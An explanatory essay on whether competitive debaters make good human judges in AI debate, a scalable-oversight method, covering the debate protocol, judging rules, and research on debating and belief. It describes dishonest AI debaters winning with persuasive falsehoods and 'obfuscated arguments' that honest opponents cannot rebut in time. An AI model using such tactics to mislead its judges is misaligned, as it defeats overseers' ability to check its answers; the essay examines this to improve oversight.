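# Are competitive debaters better or worse judges of AI arguments?

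## What judges do in AI debate and in debating tournaments

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them, who could not check the systems' work unaided. Researchers class such methods as scalable oversight. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer is correct. Competitive debating is much older and looks similar. Teams of students argue for and against a motion at a tournament, and an adjudicator decides who won.

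Anyone recruiting judges for AI debates will probably consider competitive debaters early on, because they have practice in following fast exchanges of arguments and noticing which points went unanswered. But they have also spent years learning what wins rounds, which may differ from what is true. Whether that background makes them better or worse judges of AI arguments depends partly on how similar judging an AI debate is to judging a tournament round.

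The choice of judge matters because the verdict is also the training signal. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of a system compete and training strengthens whatever behaviour won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for research on human judges, argues that only the judge's decisions push debaters trained this way towards the truth. If a judge regularly favours the side that cites more statistics, the debaters will learn to cite statistics, whether or not they are sound. The article also suggests that debate would amplify the reasoning of good judges and the biases of weak ones, with a threshold of ability somewhere between the two. It offers this threshold as an intuition and does not measure where it lies.

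### The AI debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic protocol. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instruction might be to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

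In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In experiments, researchers usually assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other to find out whether the honest side wins. If an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should end up honest.

AI debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one debater, Alice, says that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. The judge cannot count them all. The other debater, Bob, asks Alice to divide her total into the primes below 500,000 and the primes above. If her total is false and her two figures add up to it, at least one of them must also be false. Bob picks a half with a false figure and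 asks her to divide it again. After about twenty divisions they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking whether that number is prime, without understanding the whole count.

The general argument is based on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a single finished answer can handle the problems in a class named NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If Bob can reply once, Alice needs a statement *x* that still convinces the judge *H* about the question *q* after every possible reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula. With enough turns and perfect play, the same limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving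 and colleagues presented this as an analogy, since a human judge is not an algorithm and real debaters do not play perfectly.

Later work found problems on the debaters' side. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the 2018 framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially many. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 revealed a more practical problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that a debater with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument to which the honest opponent could find no short rebuttal. These "obfuscated arguments", as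 researchers call them, are a counterexample to the hope that lies are easy to refute. The judge sees a case that looks complete and an opponent who can only insist that something in it is wrong.

In the only experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in full, the judge was a small image classifier rather than a human. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and with random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two agents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The classifier's mistakes had been scattered fairly widely with random pixels, but in debate the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because agents could reveal only white pixels,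 so the honest agent could never show a black gap where an 8 would have had a line.

Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A consistent weakness shared by a few dozen human judges could then affect a very large number of verdicts that no person reviewed.

Some versions of the protocol also let the judge ask questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates why with an informal trial in which two debaters argued over a problem in theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake, but had no idea what the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

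Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater contributes. In consultancy, a single expert tries to convince the judge of one answer, which may be wrong. The judge can often question the expert, but no opponent rebuts the expert's claims. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy on the same questions, the opponent's rebuttals are the likely reason.

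### Accuracy and calibration

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends up favouring the true answer. Random guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time, so the useful measure is the margin over chance or, better still, over the accuracy of similar judges in consultancy.

To measure a judge's accuracy, experimenters need known-answer questions, whose answers they know but the judge does not. They also need debaters with some advantage over the judge, since otherwise the judge might as well answer alone. Debaters who reason much better than their judges were hard to find in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more instead. Information asymmetry is a set-up based on this idea, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, human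 debaters argued about the contents of a story and could quote passages as evidence, while the judges questioned them.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence on each of 50 answers. The judge is well calibrated at that level if 40 are right, and overconfident if only 30 are. A judge can be fairly accurate but very badly calibrated, for example by getting 72 out of 100 questions right while claiming to be 99% sure of every answer.

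Calibration has a practical use in AI debate. Irving and colleagues noted that if people judge some kinds of question better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they cannot judge with confidence. Developers could then leave debates on those questions out of training. This only works if judges are unsure when they are likely to be wrong, and a persuasive liar might make them confident in a wrong answer.

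### How adjudicators decide a tournament round

University debaters in much of the world use the British Parliamentary format, whose best-known event is the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC). WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) describes a round with four teams of two speakers, two teams on each side of the motion. The organisers announce the motion and each team's position fifteen minutes before the round, so debaters do not choose their side. Speeches last seven minutes, and during the middle five, opponents may offer brief interruptions, which the speaker can accept or refuse. A panel of judges ranks the four teams from first to fourth, by consensus if possible and by majority vote if time runs out. The judges do not vote on the motion, and two teams that argued the same side can finish first and last.

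Under the manual, the winner is the team that was most "persuasive with respect to the burdens" its side has to prove, while keeping to the rules of the format. A burden is whatever a side has to show for its case to succeed. To decide how persuasive a team was, adjudicators look for plausible reasons, clearly explained. They give no credit for a stylish sentence that contains no reason, for the number of arguments or for their cleverness. The manual instructs them to imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter", an open-minded person who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge and does not fall for sophistry.

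Adjudicators also set aside much of their own knowledge in order to judge as that voter would. They may use what any regular newspaper reader would know, such as that Russia is a major oil producer, but not their own expertise. They may not supply a rebuttal that the other teams failed to make, or reject a claim merely because they disagree with it or see a flaw in it. Debaters call this general approach blank-slate judging, which means deciding a round only on what the debaters said. In British Parliamentary debate, though, a claim that plainly contradicts common knowledge earns little or no credit even if nobody challenges it.

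WUDC has revised the manual several times since, most recently for its 2026 championship in Sofia, but the basic standard has lasted. The Spanish-language rules in DebateUP's *Documentos importantes para tu participación* were prepared for a university league in December 2025 and derive from the WUDC revision of 2021 to 2023. They keep the same winning criterion and the same kind of imagined voter. In one of their examples, the voter knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons but not what the results were, so a team can take the tests for granted but has to support any claims about the results with analysis.

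American policy debate has a simpler line-up of two teams of two, one arguing for a change of policy and the other against it. Its adjudicators have more freedom to choose a standard. Guidance from NFHS, the national federation for high-school activities in the United States, lists three they may adopt. Under "stock issues", the side proposing the change must prove a fixed list of points. Under "policymaking", the adjudicator compares the options roughly as a legislator would. The third is "tabula rasa", Latin for "blank slate". Whichever they adopt, adjudicators are to base the decision on the arguments the debaters presented, and the guidance warns them against doing the debaters' work for them.

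Policy debate judges take notes in a format called a flow. They give each speech its own column and write each reply beside the argument it answers, so they can trace a dispute across the page. An empty space beside an argument shows that the other side never answered it, and many judges treat such a "dropped" argument as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a short handout, tells judges to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it. The rule is meant to be fair to students, who choose neither the topic nor their side, and it leaves the job of correcting a false claim to the opposing team.

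Not all judges accept an argument just because the other side left it unanswered. One adjudicator warns in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection that debaters can consult about the people judging them, that a barely developed argument may fail to persuade even if the other side drops it. Under WUDC's manual, an unanswered argument keeps whatever force it had when the speaker made it, and adjudicators weigh it against everything else in the round. Teams can safely ignore a point that gives no reason for or against the motion. Debaters are known to abuse the convention of crediting unanswered arguments by reading out long lists of minor objections, hoping that an opponent who is short of time will miss one.

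AI debate needs a different rule. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose credit if they fail to answer every argument, whereas a debater in their protocol need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. In the prime-number example, Bob wins by pursuing a single false figure through twenty divisions. If he had to answer everything Alice said, the debate would become as long as the count it was supposed to replace. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction.

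Silence can still be evidence in AI debate. In another game that Irving and colleagues tried informally, two people, Alice and Bob, argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice described a pixel's colour falsely, Bob could reveal that pixel and win immediately, so when he did not, the judge could reasonably believe her. That inference works because Bob could see the picture and had an easy, decisive reply. It is much weaker when Bob can pursue only one point, or when the false claim is part of an obfuscated argument that he cannot untangle in time. An adjudicator who marks every empty space on the flow as a concession would treat these cases alike.

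### A round that the wrong side wins

In an invented round, with two teams for simplicity, the motion is that coastal nuclear plants should stop releasing treated water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the sea. The team in favour says that tritium has a half-life of 1,200 years, explains what a half-life is, and argues carefully that each year's releases will accumulate and burden people not yet born. Their opponents talk about the cost of storage tanks, but they are vague about the figures and never mention the half-life.

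The half-life of tritium is actually about 12 years, and the adjudicator, a physicist, notices the error. But a newspaper reader would not know the figure, and a long half-life sounds plausible for something radioactive, so the exception for common knowledge does not apply. The team in favour explained its claim and connected it to the motion, and nobody answered it. The physicist therefore votes for that team, which is the correct decision under the rules.

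Suppose the same physicist judges an AI debate about whether most of the tritium released today will still exist in a hundred years. The two debaters make the same arguments about half-life, one careful but wrong and the other vague. About 94% would remain if the half-life were 1,200 years, as the careful debater claims, but less than 0.5% would remain with the real half-life. A physicist who again rewarded the better case would pick the false answer, and training would then strengthen whatever made that case convincing. The physicist should therefore use everything they know about physics when judging an AI debate.

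The example is unrepresentative because it gives the judge knowledge that settles the matter. A judge in a serious AI debate would often know nothing decisive and would have to do much of what a good adjudicator does, such as following both lines of argument, checking each for consistency, and noticing when a reply doesn't address the point it is meant to answer. The jobs differ when the judge suspects that the better-argued side is wrong. A tournament adjudicator has to keep that suspicion out of the decision unless common knowledge supports it, while a judge trying to find the truth should weigh it and can ask the debaters about it if the protocol allows questions.

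### Competing, adjudicating and judging for truth

"Debating experience" can refer to any of three things, and people learn something different from each. Competitors learn to build a case for a side they did not choose and to find the weak points in someone else's. Their feedback is whether they won, which depends on whether adjudicators found them persuasive. This experience may well help them recognise a trick, but they gain it by arguing, and people seem to be poorly placed to judge a debate while arguing in it. WUDC's manual warns debaters that even the best adjudicator could not reliably assess a round they had just competed in, partly because debaters miss things while preparing their own speeches and partly because they listen to the other side mainly for its faults.

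Adjudicators have practice comparing the two sides of a debate. They hear both in full, reach a decision, and defend it to a panel and then to the teams. This is closer to judging an AI debate than competing is, and many debaters have done little of it. But the feedback adjudicators get comes from other adjudicators, who disagree with one another and have their own biases, and from debaters, who comment on how well the adjudicator explained the result. None of this feedback shows whether the winning side was right, and often it couldn't, because many motions are about what a government should do and have no agreed answer.

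Judging for truth with feedback means deciding questions with known answers and then learning which answer was true. Of the three kinds of experience, only this one would show the physicist in the example that a well-argued case had led to a false verdict. With enough repetition, a judge would also learn how far to trust their own confidence. Debaters don't normally get this experience from competing or adjudicating at tournaments. Debaters have served as judges in an AI debate experiment at New York University, but even a long tournament record is evidence only of a recruit's experience in competing and adjudicating.

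## The case that debating skill improves judgement

Debaters rarely learn which side of a motion was right, but the skills they practise might still help them judge an AI debate. Former competitors have defended debating for years in online forum discussions among effective altruists, who use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Some were replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised competitive debating as contrary to that kind of reasoning. They mainly argue that debaters gain habits that help them find the truth elsewhere, even if a tournament round is a poor way to settle its own motion. They were not writing about judging AI debates, so applying their claims there is a further inference.

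### Skills that might carry over

The most obvious skill is keeping track of a long exchange. Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* describes a warm-up at a Boston school in which a coach played Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire" and students wrote down as many of its rapidly listed names and events as they could. The winner caught 55. The coach also explained how to use shorthand and arrows to follow each side's points through a round.

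Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether a character in a story started a fire. The first says the character had left town that afternoon. The second points out that the last train left at noon, and the first replies with three paragraphs about how fond the character was of the house's owner. A judge with good notes would see that nobody had explained the train, and could ask about it without treating the point as conceded.

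Debaters also practise putting the other side's case in their own words. One former competitor, who had judged more debates than they had spoken in, described learning to listen closely enough to repeat an argument about as well as the speaker had made it. In an AI debate about whether a drug works, one side might cite a successful trial and the other might object that the trial left out patients over 70. The objection is compatible with the trial result, so the verdict depends on which patients the question is about. Restating the objection fairly would help a judge avoid mistaking it for a claim that the drug is useless. Bo Seo, a champion debater, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that debaters learn "how to find the heart of a dispute". That skill might have helped the lay judge who misunderstood the question in the informal computer science trial.

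Another argument is that people who have used a trick are quicker to spot it. Some school debaters keep an argument vague until their last minute of speaking, when the other side has no time left to answer. Anyone who has won a round this way should be wary of a striking new claim in an AI debater's final turn. But making arguments and assessing them may be partly separate skills. *Argumentative Reasoning* (Ricco, 2025), a review of research on how children and adolescents argue, notes that students who justify claims well in their own essays can still fail to identify the main claim and its evidence in someone else's text. Adult debaters have had far more practice, so the gap may be smaller for them.

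Debating may also teach people to distrust the feeling of being convinced. The same former competitor remembered being thoroughly persuaded by better debaters on one side of a question, then just as thoroughly by better debaters on the other. After that, finding an argument compelling no longer seemed like strong evidence that it was true. Arguing both sides might have a similar effect. Education Next's *Intellectual Combat*, written by a debate coach, describes students changing their views on many topics over several years of tournaments in which they defended each side equally often.

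In an AI debate, a judge with this habit might report 60% confidence after a strong opening statement where another would report 95%, and would keep looking for problems. One of the forum's defenders of debating acknowledged that debaters might become more modest than the evidence warrants. A judge who is right on 85% of questions but never reports more than 60% confidence is also badly calibrated, and developers who left low-confidence debates out of training would then discard many correct verdicts.

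One forum commenter suggested that good reasoning requires both the ability to spot bad arguments and the habit of looking for them in one's own ideas. Debating probably helps people who lack the ability but harms those who lack the habit. If that is right, judging AI debates should suit debaters better than most kinds of reasoning do, because judges spend nearly all their time on arguments that aren't their own and have no side to defend. The advantage is incomplete because a judge who forms a view halfway through then has an idea of their own to protect.

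All of this is personal testimony. The former competitor who had mostly judged doubted that debating was the best way to learn any of these skills, and would have advised a friend to read about them instead. They also suspected that judging had taught them more than speaking. *What I got from 1.5 years in slightly competitive debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits a Dutch debating club with making its writer "more open-minded" and a better scientist. A commenter who had debated a lot in college replied that debating had neither helped nor hurt their reasoning. People who enjoyed debating are presumably more likely to write about its benefits.

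### Tests of critical thinking

Researchers have looked for these benefits using tests of critical thinking, which often ask people to decide whether a conclusion follows from the information given. The best-known summary is a 1999 meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues of studies on communication training. *Debate as an educational tool* (2013), a book chapter on how debate affects students, reports that the meta-analysis covered 17 studies and found improvements regardless of the test or research design. Forensics, the American name for competitive speaking and debating, produced the largest gains.

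Across all the kinds of training, including ordinary communication classes, the average correlation with critical-thinking scores was 0.18 in studies that followed people over time and 0.20 in studies that compared people with and without training. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allen and colleagues also described the result as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which sounds much larger. They got that figure by converting a correlation *r* into two success rates, 0.5 + *r*/2 and 0.5 − *r*/2. With *r* = 0.18, about 59% of trained people and 41% of untrained people would score in the top half, and 59 is 44% more than 41. The difference in average scores is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores are spread.

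Neither kind of study deals fully with self-selection. If debaters score higher than non-debaters at a single point in time, they may have done so before they joined. Following the same people over time accounts for where they started, but students improve anyway. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education. A debater's improvement between the first and third year is therefore weak evidence that debating helped, unless researchers also follow similar students who don't debate.

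Research on critical-thinking teaching in general gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports results from a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in studies that tested a single group before and after teaching, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. So teaching does improve critical thinking, but the weakest designs make it look about 30% more effective than the strongest ones do. Few studies of debating use the strongest designs.

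Walker and Kettler's study, *Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents* (2020), came closer than most studies to measuring what a judge does. They taught debate to 17 American pupils aged about 13. Before and after the course, the pupils read pairs of short magazine articles that took opposite sides of an issue, and identified each author's claim, reasons, evidence and type of reasoning. Scorers did not know which answers came from before the course. Scores rose by 0.41 standard deviations, and by 0.40 on a standard critical-thinking test. But the study had no control group, so practice on the tasks or a few months of growing up could explain some of the gain. Pupils also earned marks for describing an argument correctly, and did not have to decide which author was right.

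Studies of medical training suggest that preparation may account for much of the benefit of debating. *Debate-Based Learning in Postgraduate Medical Education* (Chen, Gurm and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 trainee doctors took part in a debate and attended a lecture, with a quiz before and after each. Their average score rose from 78.3% to 85.5% with the debate and from 52.5% to 61.7% with the lecture. They scored much higher after the debate than after the lecture, but the gap was already there before the sessions, and their scores rose slightly less during the debate. Chen and colleagues found no research that separates the effects of preparing from those of arguing with an opponent or being given a side. A judge in an AI debate usually cannot prepare, especially under information asymmetry.

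Much of the other medical evidence consists of participants' opinions of their own progress. In one study covered by *Systematic review of the use of debates in health professions education*, 71% of trainees agreed that their performance on a topic had improved. In *To debate or not to debate?*, Amar-Gavrilman and Bentwich (2022) instead filmed what 44 students said in four medical ethics discussion groups. One group argued for or against a position regardless of their own views, then discussed the case freely. Over the year, its median count of remarks that showed several signs of critical thinking at once rose from 14.5 to 29. Its count of remarks with several signs of uncritical thinking also rose slightly, while the other groups' counts fell. Because there was only one full debating group, its facilitator or particular students could have caused either change.

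Studies with control groups are more encouraging, though most are not about competitive debating. Ricco's review included training studies only if they had a control group. Many of these used structured discussions between pupils who disagreed, with time to prepare and reflect. Programmes as short as five weeks led young adolescents to use more counterarguments and consider both sides more often, and some of these skills carried over from social topics to scientific ones. This is good evidence that practice in arguing can improve reasoning. But the successful programmes taught what Ricco calls deliberative argument, in which both people want to reach the truth, rather than argument aimed only at winning. Some programmes improved pupils' arguing without improving their knowledge of the subject.

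### School results and who joins a debate team

The largest studies measure school results. Schueler and Larned (2024), in *Resolved*, examined ten years of records from Boston, covering 3,515 students who joined a policy debate team. Joining was voluntary, and debaters already had better primary-school reading scores and attendance than classmates who never joined, so Schueler and Larned compared each student's results in debating years with their results in other years. Reading scores were about 13% of a standard deviation higher in debating years, which they equate to two-thirds of a typical year's learning. The gain was larger on questions about comprehension and analysis (10%) than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (6%). It was also larger for students who started with the lowest reading scores (24%) than for those who started with the highest (10%).

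Comparing students with themselves removes differences that stay the same from year to year, such as family background, but not changes that happen at the same time as joining. A student might take up debating in the year they become keener on school, and would probably have read better that year anyway. Schueler and Larned answer that this kind of selection should have raised maths scores too, and the effect on maths was much smaller. Maths scores still rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, nearly half the reading gain. Their results also changed little when they left out students who debated for several years or who started in ninth grade. Debating probably caused at least part of the reading gain.

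*How competitive debate can improve public education* (Litan, Willingham and Schueler, 2023) points out that reading programmes tested in randomised trials raise scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation on average. (Willingham runs the Boston Debate League, which organises the teams.) A gain of 13% is therefore large for a school district, but it is small for someone choosing judges, since it would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Five years of debating was associated with a much larger gain, 36% of a standard deviation, but that estimate rests on 14 students.

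The evidence on graduation is weaker. Schueler and Larned found that 80% of debaters finished high school within five years, compared with 68% of similar students at schools without a debate team. They also found that debaters were more likely to go on to college, but acknowledge that self-selection could explain some or all of that difference.

In an earlier Chicago study, Anderson and Mezuk (2012) compared 2,449 debaters with 9,730 randomly chosen students from the same schools and years, according to CrimeSolutions' *Urban Debate League*, a US government review. The debaters scored 1.57 points higher in reading and 0.55 points higher in maths on the ACT, a college admissions test with a top score of 36. They were also more likely to be girls and less likely to be at risk of dropping out. Anderson and Mezuk relied entirely on statistical adjustment to account for such differences, and they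 could not adjust for things missing from school records, such as how much a student already enjoyed arguing.

Self-selection matters less for recruiting judges than for training them. If debaters read well only because good readers choose to debate, joining a debating club won't make people better readers, but a recruiter who hires debaters will still get good readers. Hiring debaters only helps if they read better than the other people the recruiter could hire. Debaters in Boston read better than their classmates, but that doesn't mean university debaters read better than other graduates who apply for the same job. A recruiter could also give every applicant a reading test.

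### Reading well and judging what is true

Reading tests don't measure whether students can tell if a passage is true. If students have to pick the sentence that supports the author's claim, the correct answer is the same whether the claim is true or false. In the tritium example, a student could get full marks for explaining how a half-life of 1,200 years supports the argument about accumulation and still believe the false figure. Tests of critical thinking have a similar limit when test-takers have to accept a set of statements and judge whether a conclusion follows from them.

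These skills should still help with some AI debates. When the two sides quote from a text that the judge cannot read in full, the side defending a false answer often has to use a quotation that does not quite support it, and a careful reader is more likely to notice. The advantage would be smaller when both sides' quotations fit their claims and the judge has to work out what each has left out. Schueler and Larned call for better measures of critical thinking, including the ability to tell fact from opinion. None of the studies above measured how often competitive debaters picked the true answer after hearing two people argue for opposite answers, or compared them with similar non-debaters on that task.

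There may also be quicker ways to teach the same habits. Bishop (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, reported a field experiment on a college class designed to reduce several specific reasoning errors. The reductions were larger than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. The tests differ too much from those in the debating studies for a direct comparison, and Bishop did not test whether the students became better at judging debates. But the result fits the former competitor's suspicion that people could learn these habits more directly than by joining a debating club.

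## The case that debating skill distorts judgement

Debaters win by persuading adjudicators of a side they did not choose. After years of this, they may come to value whatever persuades, and in an AI debate they might then reward the better performance over the true answer. William MacAskill made a broader version of this complaint in 2017. He objected that debaters aim to defend a point of view instead of working out what is true, and that "rhetoric tends to take precedence over evidence and logic" (quoted in Limberg and Barnes, 2019, *What Our Politics Needs Now*).

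### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill proposed replacing debates with "anti-debates", in which participants start by stating their own views. Scorers mark them on the breadth of their arguments, their understanding of the opposing view, whether their confidence in their beliefs is appropriate, and their willingness to change their minds. Limberg and Barnes, who wanted politicians to try the format, added that participants should satisfy the other person that they understand an argument before disagreeing with it. In their imagined session between two American presidential candidates, Elizabeth Warren gains two points for questions that help her understand Andrew Yang's plan for a universal basic income, and loses one for a question meant as an attack. Yang later loses a point for giving up on one of her objections.

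Someone who had practised anti-debating a lot would have rehearsed changing their mind and saying how sure they are, both of which a judge needs to do. But anti-debating has its own incentive problem. Scorers can't tell whether a participant's confidence is appropriate without knowing how strong the evidence is, and that is often what's in dispute. Participants could also learn to fake open-mindedness, for instance by claiming a more extreme view than they hold and then abandoning it.

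The best reply to MacAskill came from a former debater on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued that people who have to defend a side may think of arguments that would never have occurred to them from a neutral position. As a result, everyone in the room, including the adjudicators, may understand the question better. AI debate relies on much the same idea, since it does not need impartial debaters.

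This reply works well as a defence of adversarial formats, but it relies more on the judge. All the participants in MacAskill's anti-debate are supposed to care about the truth, while in an AI debate the judge may be the only one who does. If the judge scores rhetoric instead, there may be nobody trying to find the truth.

### What adjudicators teach debaters

Competitive debaters get a verdict after every round and adapt to what wins, even when it has little to do with the quality of their reasoning. In an online discussion of AI debate, one AI safety researcher said that debaters misuse buzzwords such as "structural reasons", or speak very quickly, because adjudicators reward them for it. The researcher had won what they called the biggest debating tournament in the world and chaired its open final as an adjudicator a year later. They said they had noticed something similar in a few of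 their own AI debate experiments, but gave no results.

A phrase like "structural reasons" should introduce an explanation of why an outcome is generally likely. Once adjudicators associate the phrase with good analysis, a debater may get some of the credit just for saying it. Speaking quickly lets a debater make more arguments than the other side has time to answer. A commenter in another forum discussion said that time limits favour familiar arguments, since a speaker can skip the steps that everyone already knows. This can help make common arguments even more common.

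Adjudicators could pass these preferences on. *Self-Persuasion*, a study of debaters' beliefs by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), reports that the chief adjudicators who set the motions at big tournaments tend to be known for winning major championships or judging their final stages. Competitors also put a lot of time into meeting the standard. *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a personal blog post, estimates that the top competitors in American policy debate spend about ten weeks of the summer at training camps.

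A recruiter who picked the debaters with the most trophies would get the people who had adapted best to what adjudicators want. This is a problem only where adjudicators want something other than good reasoning, in which case the champions' judgement is probably distorted most.

Many debaters would answer that they know debate is a game. One former policy debater in the discussion of AI debate called the format's plans and counterplans ridiculous, and said every debater they had met would agree. People who see the scoring rules this clearly might easily drop them when the task changes.

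### How tournament habits could mislead a judge

The most obvious risk is that debaters will treat an unanswered argument as established. How much an opponent's silence should count depends on how often that opponent would let a false claim pass. Suppose a judge initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that an honest opponent would never dispute a true one. If the opponent has plenty of space and would let only 10% of false claims pass, silence raises the probability that the claim is true to about 91%. If the opponent can pursue only one point and would let 80% of false claims pass, silence raises it to only about 56%. An adjudicator who treats the claim as conceded in both cases would be slightly overconfident in the first and far too confident in the second.

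Judging by the number of arguments causes a similar error. Suppose one AI debater offers five weak pieces of evidence, each 1.2 times as likely to exist if that debater's answer is true as if it is false. The other debater offers a single piece for which the ratio is 10. If the five are independent, their combined ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so the single piece is about four times as strong. A judge who began at 50% should now give the second debater's answer a probability of about 80%, but a judge who counted arguments would favour the first. If the five pieces all come from the same source, their combined evidence is even weaker.

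WUDC's manual rules this out, but the temptation is probably greater in policy debate, where adjudicators can see from their notes (the "flow") how many arguments remain unrefuted.

Setting aside one's own knowledge could do harm even when the judge is not an expert. A judge who once worked in a hospital might doubt an AI debater's claim that a ward with 20 beds had 60 nurses on duty overnight. That doubt should lower the judge's confidence in the debater and is worth a question, though it would not settle which debater was right. An adjudicator used to blank-slate judging may feel that raising the doubt is the other side's job.

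Clear structure is a more awkward case, because it does help people follow an argument. One of debating's defenders joked that debaters answer innocuous questions with numbered, three-point replies, and considered the clarity a virtue. When a student has had fifteen minutes to prepare, a well-organised speech is some evidence that they understand their case. But AI systems can organise a false answer as neatly as a true one, so a judge can infer very little from neatness. Fast delivery doesn't matter in a written debate, though a judge who is used to it might be too comfortable with long lists of unexplained points.

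*Speculations on improving debating*, an essay by an experienced debater, describes how debating makes people much better at noticing flaws, but also able to find them in nearly everything. In American Parliamentary debate, the proposing team may choose its own motion and prepare in advance, and many teams choose one that is close to obviously true. In the writer's experience, the opposing teams still win most of the time. The writer also remembers silencing their own doubts with a quick, plausible response that turned out to be wrong. A judge who can instantly find flaws in both AI debaters' arguments still needs a way to tell fatal flaws from minor ones to work out which answer is true.

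According to the same essay, almost nobody checks the facts after a round, even though checking has become easy. This might leave debaters with little sense of how often a convincing claim is false.

These are all guesses about what adjudicators would do in an unfamiliar task, and clear instructions might prevent several of the errors. There is much better evidence on whether arguing for a side changes what debaters believe.

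### Do debaters come to believe their own side?

Boyd (2026), a philosopher, argues that wanting to win makes people obstinate in the face of evidence, because changing your mind during a debate amounts to losing it. Schwardmann and colleagues (2022, *American Economic Review*) measured a related effect that they call self-persuasion. They ran field experiments at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online, run by organisers in Amsterdam and London. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries, had more than two years' experience on average, and argued 19 motions.

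Tournaments suit this question because organisers assign the sides at random. The two sides should hold the same beliefs on average beforehand, so the assignment probably caused any gap that appears later. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed debaters at the start of the tournament, after the fifteen minutes of preparation for each round, and after each round ended but before the results came out.

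In the surveys, debaters estimated two probabilities and divided some money between two charities. The first probability was that a factual statement relevant to the motion was true. For example, when the motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help the proposition, the side arguing for the motion. Debaters also estimated the probability that proposition teams would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. This excluded their own debate, so they were rating the strength of the side and not their own ability. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to split the money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, such as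 a group campaigning for free movement.

Debaters had a financial reason to be honest about the first two. If a debater gave probability *p* to a statement, their chance of winning a cash prize was 1 − (*R* − *p*)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, people do best by reporting what they believe. Debaters also answered different factual questions before and after each debate, so they could not repeat their earlier answers to look consistent.

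At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same. The table shows the gap between the sides' beliefs after preparation and after the debate. A positive number means debaters leaned towards the side they had to argue.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
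| Confidence in the side's chances elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online only) |
| Charity donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Before the debate, the gap in factual beliefs between debaters on opposite sides was about 7 percentage points, give or take roughly two, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If both sides moved equally, a debater who would otherwise have said 50% said about 53.5% or 46.5%, depending on the side they drew. The gap in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and absent on a few others.

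Debaters then spent an hour listening to the other side, which made little difference. Across the same tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about two points and the gap in confidence widened by about one, but neither change was statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so they could easily have missed a smaller fall. The debaters had not ignored their opponents, since at the online tournaments the average number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs was still about four points on the second day, after most of them had argued other motions.

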